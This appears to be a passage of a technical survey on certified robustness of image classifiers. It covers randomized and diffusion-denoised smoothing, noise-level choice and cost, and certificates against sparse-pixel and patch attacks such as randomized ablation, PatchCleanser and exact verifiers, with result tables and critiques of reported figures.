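where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of that distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

An attacker who adds e to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by e. If e is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that f can't treat them very differently. To find the worst case, Cohen and colleagues consider every possible classifier that gives the winning label a share p of the original cloud. The one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to e, and its share after the attack is

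Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖e‖/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the winning label keeps at least 91 percent of the votes after an attack of length 0.5 and at least 63 percent after one of length 1. At length 1.16, its guaranteed share falls to 50 percent, and the label could change. The vote share alone can't certify any change outside the L2 ball of this radius, because for any such change some classifier with the same p would give a different label.

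Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a number that lies below the true p with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If this number exceeds ½, put it into the formula in place of p and return the label and radius. Otherwise, abstain.

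The second sample has to be new because the label with the most votes in the first sample tends to have an inflated share of the votes there. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the lower bound on p is about 98.9 percent, and the radius drops from 1.16 to just under 1.15.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 agree, the lower bound is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the maximum radius is 3.2σ, and raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million. This limit is why certified accuracy in published results often declines slowly with the radius and then drops to zero.

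Returning a label without a radius takes far fewer copies. If 100 copies split their votes between two labels, the winner needs at least 67 to keep the chance of returning the wrong one below 0.1 percent. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 copies and on 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can use a change slightly shorter than the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain, even though the change can't alter the label of g.

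### Why a denoiser doesn't break the proof

The theorem applies to "any deterministic or random function" f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. After noise is added, a copy of the attacked image is statistically similar to a copy of the clean one. Post-processing that uses only the noisy copy, and not the submitted image, can't make the two easier to tell apart. This is true whether the post-processing is JPEG compression, iterative hard thresholding or a diffusion model.

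The defender only has to measure the vote share, rather than bound the recovery error and the robust radius separately. With σ = 0.5, a denoiser that leads to the right label on 99 percent of noisy copies gives a radius of 1.16, while 80 percent gives 0.42. At 40 percent, the system may abstain, or return a wrong label if another one has a majority. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found that diffusion purification usually moves an attacked image farther from the clean original, but this doesn't affect whether a smoothing certificate is valid.

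The proof requires that no step after the noise is added uses the submitted image again. The theorem therefore can't certify three of the purifiers discussed earlier, though they may resist attacks. NADD pulls its result towards a target near the submitted image, and MimicDiffusion uses that image to guide every denoising step. The reverse-only purifier adds no noise at the start, so its network takes the attacked image directly as input.

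The certificate also requires counting the classifier's vote on every noisy copy. If a defender discards copies that look unhelpful, the remaining ones no longer follow the Gaussian distribution that the proof assumes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) gives a certificate for some such filters. It requires the copies that pass the filter to have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, wherever the Gaussian is centred. In a test on 2,000 images similar to CIFAR-10, smoothing without a filter was still stronger at a radius of 0.2.

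The system has to draw new noise for each input, because the guarantee covers an attacker who knows everything about the system except the noise it will draw next.

### From trained denoisers to diffusion models

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so smoothing alone certifies very little for them. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a standard ImageNet classifier directly and got a certified accuracy of only 4 percent at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues had avoided this problem by training their classifier on noisy images, which gave 49 percent. Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and put a trained denoiser in front of it. This raised certified accuracy to 33 percent, or 31 percent when they trained the denoiser without access to the classifier's internals. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services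 from four companies.

Their denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added at a known strength, which is much easier than finding and removing an attack. On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained to preserve the classifier's label gave better certificates than one trained to match the clean pixels. Liao and colleagues had trained their denoiser in a similar way, and their defense failed once attackers took the denoiser into account. This kind of training is safe here because the certificate covers every change within the radius, including changes an attacker computes through the denoiser.

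Better denoisers soon became available for free. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and trained neither. A diffusion model expects an image of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is noise with standard deviation 1. Smoothing produces x + σε. Multiplying this by √α gives the form that the diffusion model expects if

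σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The defender looks up the diffusion timestep at which α satisfies this equation, rescales the noisy copy and has the network estimate the clean image. The diffusion model works with pixel values from −1 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halve the resulting radius to express it on the usual 0 to 1 scale.

Carlini and colleagues use one denoising step instead of the many that DiffPure takes. This saves a lot of computing when every image needs thousands of noisy copies, and it also gave higher accuracy. They suggest that the noisy copy already contains everything the network can learn about the original, so further steps, which add fresh noise, can only destroy information. Certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 71.1 percent at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. At a radius of 3 it was 13.1 percent, while classifiers trained specially for smoothing had reached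 up to 23.4 percent.

### More denoising steps

Later methods returned to several denoising steps. DensePure, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2023, denoises each noisy copy in several steps, repeats this with different random numbers, and labels the copy by a vote among the results. The usual vote over copies follows. The certificate remains valid because the extra randomness comes after the smoothing noise.

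Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, found a way to let the denoiser look at the submitted image more than once. Their method starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts a clean image, the defender mixes in a little of the submitted one, and fresh noise hides part of what this reveals. The proof borrows its accounting from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much an output can reveal about its input. Looks at the image with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on count as a single look with noise σ, where

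1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Four looks with a noise level of 2, for example, count as one look with a noise level of 1. Once the defender has used up the total allowed for the chosen σ, they can no longer use the submitted image to guide the denoising. The radius then follows from σ and the votes as usual.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues compared the methods on 250 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the correct label won the vote by enough that the classifier did not abstain. This is the certified accuracy at a radius of zero. The last two methods take five votes for each noisy copy.

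| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive denoising | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |

One step is enough at σ = 1, but several steps with voting help when there is more noise. The adaptive method's lead over DensePure is two or three images, which could easily be chance. Its printed algorithm starts the budget at 1/σ, although the proof requires 1/σ². These are equal at σ = 1, but for larger σ the printed value would reveal more of the image than the certificate allows. This may be a misprint, but it needs checking before anyone relies on the results at σ = 1.5 and 2.0. Shpilevskiy and colleagues report no accuracies at larger radii, so their results don't show how much protection the extra votes would add.

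### Training the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes

The largest reported gains since then come from changing the classifier instead of the denoiser. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from a simple formula for the recovery error of one-step denoising. If the true noise is ε and the network estimates ε̂, the output is

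x + σ · (ε − ε̂).

Any mistake in estimating the noise therefore ends up in the image, multiplied by σ. The classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as covariate shift. Carlini and colleagues had already improved their results by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues draw random noise, adjust it by one gradient step to make the denoised image harder to classify, and fine-tune the classifier to label that image correctly. This resembles adversarial training, except that it searches for harmful noise instead of a harmful change to the image.

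On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1, certified accuracy was 23.0 percent without fine-tuning, 42.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 46.6 percent with the hard cases. The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet for the main stages of this work. Each entry uses the best noise level for that radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 12 |
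| Custom denoiser (2020) | 33 | 14 | 6 | not reported |
| One-step diffusion denoising (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 13.1 |
| Training on the denoiser's mistakes (2025) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 29 |

The last row has the highest figures in the table at every radius, but they come from only 100 images, so each has a margin of error of roughly nine points. The comparison within the study is somewhat stronger, since ordinary fine-tuning gave 68, 59, 49 and 22 percent at the same radii.

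On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the radius. The fine-tuned system of Carlini and colleagues leads at small radii, with 79.3 percent at 0.25 and 65.5 percent at 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues lead at 0.75 and 1, with 54.6 and 46.6 percent, compared with 48.7 and 35.5 for the older system. Surprisingly, they do so with a smaller classifier. This may be partly because their system gives up more accuracy on clean images, with 75.2 percent at a radius of 1 compared with 81.5 for the older system. They also tested only 500 images instead of the full 10,000, so their results should be repeated on the full set.

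### Covering small changes to every pixel

Most attacks on purifiers in earlier sections used an L-infinity budget, while Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 ball. If an attacker changes each of d values by at most ε, the total change has an L2 length of at most ε√d, so the certified radius must be at least that large to cover the whole L-infinity budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, even a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.09.

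The same conversion shows what a vote over DiffPure could certify. DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise to the submitted image and doesn't use that image again in its later steps, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies. The calculation below is not from any of the papers. It assumes DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting, t* = 0.1, and the standard schedule, in which the noise rate rises linearly from 0.1 at t = 0 to 20 at t = 1.

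These settings give α = exp(−0.1095) = 0.896. The noise level is σ = √(0.104/0.896) = 0.34 for pixel values from −1 to 1, or 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1. With 100,000 purifications that all agree, the certified radius is 3.8 × 0.17 ≈ 0.65. This covers L-infinity changes of about 3/255, well short of the 8/255 that researchers normally test. If 99 percent of purifications get the same label, the radius is at most 0.40. Kassis and colleagues attacked votes over 128 purifications, which could certify a radius of at most 0.28 at the same confidence level, even if they were unanimous.

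Adding votes isn't a practical way to certify a radius of 1.74, which is about ten times DiffPure's σ, because it would take around 10²⁵ unanimous purifications. The defender has to add more noise instead. With 100,000 unanimous votes, t* would have to be at least 0.24, and with a vote share of 99 percent, about 0.34. The best settings in the tests by Nie and colleagues were between 0.075 and 0.15, so the noise level that works best against known attacks is much too low for a certificate at the standard budget.

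The vote share can't rule out a successful attack on DiffPure between 0.65 and 1.74, but this doesn't mean that DiffPure fails there. However, known attacks do succeed on many images within the 8/255 budget.

A system designed for smoothing can certify some images against the whole attack budget. With σ = 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 32.0 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.75, just above the 1.74 needed to cover the budget, compared with 26.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. With 500 images, the margin of error is about four points either way. Unlike the attack scores for DiffPure, the certified figure is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, apart from the small chance of error in the vote count. The system gives up clean accuracy for this guarantee, reaching only 60.0 percent.

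Certifying a radius of 6.09 on ImageNet remains out of reach. It requires σ of at least 1.6, even with 100,000 unanimous votes, so the noise's standard deviation would exceed the range of pixel values. At σ = 2, the best method in the comparison by Shpilevskiy and colleagues was right on only 32.0 percent of images at a radius of zero. If they measure σ on the same scale, certifying a radius of 6.09 at σ = 2 would require about 99.9 percent of the votes on each image to agree.

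High resolution isn't the only cause, because larger versions of the same picture tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If both sides of the picture double, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the defender can double σ. The radius needed for a fixed L-infinity budget also doubles, so the two effects cancel. The underlying problem is that small changes to every pixel can add up in one direction, while the noise must be large enough to hide a change in any direction.

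### Choosing the amount of noise

A published table can use a different σ for every radius, but a deployed system has to choose one before it is attacked. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measures how much is lost by fixing σ, using one-step diffusion denoising on CIFAR-10. The first three rows below use a fixed σ, and the last uses a σ chosen separately for each image. All figures are percentages.

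| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 7.32 |
| Chosen per image, fine-tuned classifier | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 |

If the system chooses σ for each image, an attacker could alter the image to change that choice. Sun and colleagues therefore smooth the choice as well. A first vote over noisy copies picks σ and gives a radius within which that choice can't change. A second vote, using the chosen σ, picks the label and gives its own radius. The certificate covers the smaller of the two radii. Because the two votes' chances of error add up, each vote is allowed half of the total. With 10,000 copies, this lowers the largest radius a vote can certify only slightly, from 3.20σ to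 3.17σ. Sun and colleagues have formalized their proofs in Lean.

Their system beats Multiscale, the previous method for adapting σ to the image, at most radii. But in the table, a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than their system at every radius up to 1.25, even without fine-tuning, and the same is true on ImageNet up to a radius of 1.5. At larger radii, choosing σ per image still certifies some images, while σ = 0.5 certifies none.

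That advantage matters little if the certified accuracy is very low. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) warns that a constant classifier can inflate certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so always answering "cat" would score 10 percent at any radius. Every system in the table scores below 10 percent at radius 1.75. Hedayatnia and colleagues' result of 32.0 percent is well above it.

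### The cost of so many copies

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Adding a diffusion model increases the time. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies per second on one graphics card, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images would take 14 days. Choosing σ separately for each image adds another 60 percent. Sun and colleagues measured 22.58 seconds per image instead of 14.07, on a different card and with 10,000 copies per vote.

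A defender can run the slow certification once, on test images, and use fewer noisy copies per prediction afterwards. With 100 copies, the ImageNet system of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per prediction and was right 65 percent of the time. But users then get a label without a certified radius. To find out how stable the answer is for their own image, they have to run the full number of copies.

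Avoiding the diffusion model is another way to save time. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) works with the internal features of a pretrained network, where images of one class form roughly Gaussian clusters. In its ImageNet timings, diffusion denoising took about 8.5 times as long as ordinary smoothing, and the new method was 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion systems. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, but lower certified accuracy than diffusion denoising on ImageNet.

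*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. It treats the network as linear near the image, calculates how the noise would spread through it, and fits a simple distribution to the resulting class probabilities. The paper reports certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing and much higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of 3, it reports 76.1 percent accuracy, compared with 29.2 percent for the best earlier method it lists.

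These results need a stricter check than a faster sampler would. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower bound on the real network's vote share, and counting votes gives one with a known chance of error. A linear approximation can overestimate that share, so it yields a certificate only if the proof also bounds its error.

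## What can be guaranteed when only a few pixels or one patch are changed?

Several methods certify labels against an attacker who changes a few pixels by any amount, which is the attack the sparse Fourier defence was meant to stop. Most of them hide pixels instead of estimating their original values. On MNIST, the best methods certify a typical digit against changes to 8 to 13 pixels. On ImageNet, one method certifies 62 percent of photographs against a square patch of about a thousand pixels.

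Gaussian smoothing is a poor defense against an attacker who changes only a few pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing eight pixels can move an image by an ℓ2 distance of √8 ≈ 2.8, and smoothing certifies few images at that distance. Hiding a pixel completely works better because it removes any change to that pixel, however large.

### Voting on a few visible pixels

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) classifies thousands of copies of an image, each showing a different random selection of pixels, and returns the most common label. A changed pixel can affect a copy's label only if that copy shows the pixel.

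Suppose that each copy of an MNIST digit shows 45 of the 784 pixels and the attacker changes five. The chance that a copy hides all five is

739/784 × 738/783 × 737/782 × 736/781 × 735/780 = 0.744.

The other 25.6 percent of copies show at least one changed pixel. In general, with n pixels, v of them visible and t changed, this share is

Δ = 1 − C(n − t, v) / C(n, v),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

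Copies that hide every changed pixel are identical to copies of the clean image, so their labels stay the same. In the worst case, all the other copies switch from the right label to the same wrong one. If these make up 25.6 percent of the copies, the right label still wins as long as its original share was above 50 + 25.6 = 75.6 percent. With eight changed pixels, the threshold rises to 87.8 percent, and with more than 11, even a unanimous original vote can't guarantee the right label.

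The defender estimates the vote share by sampling, as in Gaussian smoothing. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to pick the label and 10,000 more to bound its share with 95 percent confidence. The table gives their best settings. The last column gives the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Visible pixels | Clean accuracy, ordinary classifier | Clean accuracy, with voting | Median certified pixels |
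|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

Showing more pixels makes each copy easier to classify, but also more likely to include pixels the attacker changed. With 100 visible pixels, clean accuracy on MNIST rises to 98.8 percent and the median certificate falls to 4 pixels.

The real protection may be stronger than the certificate guarantees. An attack that used only the system's outputs had to change 31 pixels in the median MNIST digit, even when an abstention counted as a success for the attack. A stronger attack could probably succeed with fewer, since changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people see a different digit.

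The classifier's input must also mark which pixels are hidden. Levine and Feizi encode each visible pixel as two values, its brightness and one minus its brightness, so black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0). A hidden pixel is (0, 0). A competing method replaced pixels with random values, so the classifier could not distinguish real pixels from noise. That method's median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels.

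As with Gaussian smoothing, the defender could add a recovery step, such as ME-Net's, without breaking the proof, as long as the step used only the visible pixels. But each copy has to show fewer than half of the pixels, because at half, a single changed pixel appears in half of the copies and no vote share is high enough for a guarantee.

### Better bounds on the same digits

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, compare later methods by their median certificate on MNIST.

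| Method | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|
| Random selections (Levine and Feizi) | 8 |
| Random selections with a tighter analysis (Jia and colleagues, 2022) | 10 |
| Fixed groups of pixels (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) | 9 or 12, depending on the variant |
| Nearest box (Pal and colleagues) | 13 |

Hammoudeh and Lowd divide the pixels into separate groups and let the classifier vote once on each group. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so changing it can alter only one vote. For example, if 60 votes split 45 to 15 in favor of the right label, changing 14 pixels still leaves that label ahead by at least 31 to 29. This certificate is deterministic, and it takes 60 classifications instead of 11,000.

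The nearest-box method, Box-NN, classifies an image without hiding any of its pixels. Each box has a label and an allowed range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the classifier returns the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most one. Suppose the nearest box is 3 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 30 away. After 13 pixels are changed, the first box is at most 16 away and any box with a different label is at least 17 away, so the classifier returns the same label.

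The reported median of 13 may be one too high. The theorem covers changes to fewer pixels than half the gap between the two distances, but the definition of certified accuracy also counts changes to exactly half. With a gap of 26, 13 changes can produce a tie. If the true median is 12, Box-NN only matches the best of the older methods. Its lead over random selections is clearer on Fashion-MNIST, with 22 pixels compared with 16.

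Pal and colleagues derived Box-NN from a theory of which data allow robust classifiers. The theory extends their L2 result to an attacker who changes t of n pixels. If a robust classifier exists, nearly all of some class must lie in a set of volume at most C · exp(−t²/n), where C depends on how much of the space the classifier assigns to that class. The bound is weak when t is small. If t = 13, n = 784 and the classifier assigns a tenth of the space to the class, the bound is 90 percent of all possible images. It becomes restrictive only when t is well above √n, which is 28 for MNIST.

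As with L2 changes, a robust classifier exists if the regions where the classes concentrate are far enough apart, with distance measured by the number of pixels that differ. Boxes are a simple way to describe such regions, but they are hard to fit to data. Pal and colleagues fit them for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and report that more complicated datasets are harder.

### Covering a patch

A patch attacker changes many more pixels, but they all lie together. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels fits into a 224 by 224 photograph in only 37,249 positions, so the defender can cover all of them with a few larger masks. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use 36 masks. By their formula, each is 64 by 64 pixels, and at least one of them completely covers any patch of this size. Their procedure works with any image classifier:

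1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and classify again. If all these labels agree, return that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority label from step 1.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. This gives 666 different images, and the defender can run the classifier on all of them.

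Suppose a clean image passes and an attacker adds a patch. Some mask covers the whole patch, and under that mask the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the classifier gives the right label. Step 1 therefore can't return a wrong label, because the masks can't all give the same wrong label. A mask that leaves some of the patch visible and produces a wrong label fails step 2, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the right label. If the majority in step 1 is wrong, step 2 tests the mask that covers the patch. That mask passes because every added mask also gives the right label, so the procedure never reaches step 3 with a wrong majority.

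This argument does not depend on what the patch covered. In terms of recovery defences, the target is the clean image with a hole in it, and the recovery error is exactly zero under the right mask. The classifier must correctly classify 666 known images, rather than every point within some distance of a target. Bafna and colleagues, by contrast, tried to rebuild the covered area in their patchwise defence.

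Xiang and colleagues report 83.9 percent clean accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer as the classifier, compared with 84.8 percent for the same classifier undefended. Their certified accuracy against a patch covering 2 percent of the image was 62.1 percent, compared with 26.0 percent for the best earlier method. Their certified accuracy fell to 46.1 percent for a 64 by 64 patch and to 20.5 percent for a patch covering a quarter of the image.

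These figures depend on the defender knowing the largest size and possible shapes of the patch. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2 percent against a square covering 1 percent of the picture and 49.8 percent against any rectangle of that area. Against two separate squares of 1 percent each, it was 45.8 percent.

The method doesn't extend well to scattered pixels. To certify an image against K patches, the classifier has to be right under every combination of 2K masks. For five separate pixels, that would mean every combination of ten masks, and a set of 36 masks has more than 250 million such combinations.

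### Successors to PatchCleanser

Several later systems keep the two rounds of masking. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) changes how the classifier learns to handle masked images. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to a network's internal features, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels.

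*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the highest recent claim, reporting 75.5 percent certified accuracy for the 2 percent patch on ImageNet. It uses a single round of masking in which the masks cover every possible patch exactly six times, so at least six masked copies should give the right label. If the copies disagree and some label appears exactly six times, the system returns that label; otherwise it returns the majority label.

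The theorems prove that the masks cover every patch, but that isn't enough to guarantee the label. The formula gives 1,176 masks for this setting. Suppose a patch fools all but one of the copies in which it remains visible. The right label then gets seven votes and the wrong one can get 1,169, so the system returns the wrong label. Such a patch may not exist for a particular image, but a certificate has to rule it out. Until someone proves that the voting rule is safe, the 75.5 percent isn't comparable to PatchCleanser's 62.1 percent. The saving in computation is also doubtful, since PatchCleanser needs at most 1,296 classifications and only 36 when the first round agrees.

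*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. PatchCleanser certifies clean test images with known labels. A deployed system could instead check whether all the two-mask labels match the label of the unmasked input. But if a patch has fooled the classifier on an image that would pass this check when clean, the mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which no longer matches the label of the unmasked input, so the check fails. The user then gets the right label but no certificate for it.

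MRCert applies up to four masks, because an image one patch away from an already patched input can differ from the clean original in two places. If the certificate holds for every such image, it also holds for the clean original, so the system gives the same label it would have given without the attack. Zhou and colleagues report 35.1 percent certified accuracy on patched ImageNet inputs at a patch size of 16 pixels. The guarantee applies only to inputs with at most one patch.

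### Checking every set of pixels

Exact verification is an attempt to prove, without modifying the classifier, that no change to t pixels alters the label it assigns to an image. This is difficult because the number of possible sets of pixels grows quickly with t. A 28 by 28 image has about 307,000 pairs, 80 million sets of three and 2.4 trillion sets of five. Checking each set separately is infeasible beyond two pixels, according to *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025).

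Verifiers therefore check many sets together. CoVerD, introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), picks larger groups of pixels so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one group. For each group, it tries to prove that the label stays the same however the pixels in that group change. One group of 20 pixels covers 15,504 sets of five. If the proof fails, CoVerD splits the group into smaller ones.

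Affine bounds speed this up. Once the verifier has bounded the margin from below by a weighted sum of the pixels, it can calculate how far each pixel could lower that sum. The worst attack on the sum changes the t pixels that can lower it most, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for all 784 changing at once. Adding this step made CoVerD about three times faster on average.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further by fixing changed pixels one at a time. The verifier fixes one changed pixel and bounds the effect of the other four, wherever they are. If the bound shows that the label can't change, this covers 15 billion sets of five pixels at once. If not, the verifier fixes a second pixel and recomputes the bound. An exact solver handles any cases still unresolved after all five are fixed.

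On eleven small networks, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 images against five changed pixels, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. The 740 exclude images that the network misclassified or on which a known attack succeeded. Across all 100 test images per network, certified accuracy on MNIST ranged from 47 to 72 percent with five changed pixels and from 13 to 55 percent with six. Each image had a 30-minute time limit.

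Better search can only delay the combinatorial problem, since going from five pixels to six multiplies the number of pixel sets by 130. The bounds are also looser for larger networks. For a network with about 35,000 neurons, Deng and colleagues tested only three changed pixels, and successful proofs took 13 minutes on average.

### Compared with sparse recovery

The table sets these methods beside the sparse Fourier defence. The figures come from different classifiers, so small differences mean little.

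| Method | What the image must satisfy | What is proved | Size of change covered | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Fourier recovery | Few large coefficients, and enough pixels | The reconstruction is close to the compressed image | None on MNIST at the tested setting | 88.5% on Fashion-MNIST |
| Random selections of pixels | The right label wins by a wide margin when few pixels are visible | The label, with 95% confidence | 8 pixels (median, MNIST) | 96.7%, down from 99.1% |
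| Nearest box | Much closer to a box of its own class than to any other | The label | 12 or 13 pixels (median, MNIST) | Below the best settings for random selections |
| Exact verification | The bounds or the solver succeed for every set of pixels | The label | 5 pixels for 47 to 72% of MNIST images | Unchanged |
| PatchCleanser | The right label under every pair of masks | The label | One 32 by 32 patch for 62.1% of ImageNet images | 83.9%, down from 84.8% |

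Sparse recovery infers each changed pixel from the rest of the image, so a proof about the label must also account for the recovery error. If the defender hides the changed pixels instead, there is no recovery error to bound. The defender then only needs to know how often the classifier is right with part of the image missing, and can measure this by running it.

Sparse recovery has the practical advantage of classifying one reconstruction instead of dozens or thousands of copies. On large enough images, its theorem also covers more changed pixels than these certificates, but it guarantees only the reconstruction, not the classification.

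### When the decisive detail is small

Hiding pixels works only if the visible pixels still identify the class. Suppose a 28 by 28 picture of a Q differs from an O only in the ten pixels of its tail. When each copy shows 45 pixels, 55 percent show no part of the tail. If the classifier reads those copies as an O, the vote will misclassify the Q even without an attacker.

No method could certify both letters against five changes, because an image halfway between them is within five changes of each. But a classifier that sees the whole image can at least tell the unaltered letters apart.

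PatchCleanser has the same problem with small objects. If one mask hides a bird completely, the classifier may label that copy "branch". The bird stays hidden when more masks are added, so all the labels in the second round may also be "branch", in which case the procedure returns "branch" for a clean photograph. This seems to be uncommon on ImageNet, where clean accuracy drops by less than a percentage point. Hidden objects are a bigger problem for certification, which fails if any pair of masks hides too much.

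The masks are also larger than the patch, so they can hide objects that the patch couldn't. A 64 by 64 mask has four times the area of the 32 by 32 patch it is meant to cover. Each mask can be smaller if more are used, but PatchCleanser already takes about two thirds of a second per image with 36 masks. A faster version with fewer, larger masks takes 0.08 seconds and certifies 44.3 percent of images instead of 62.2.
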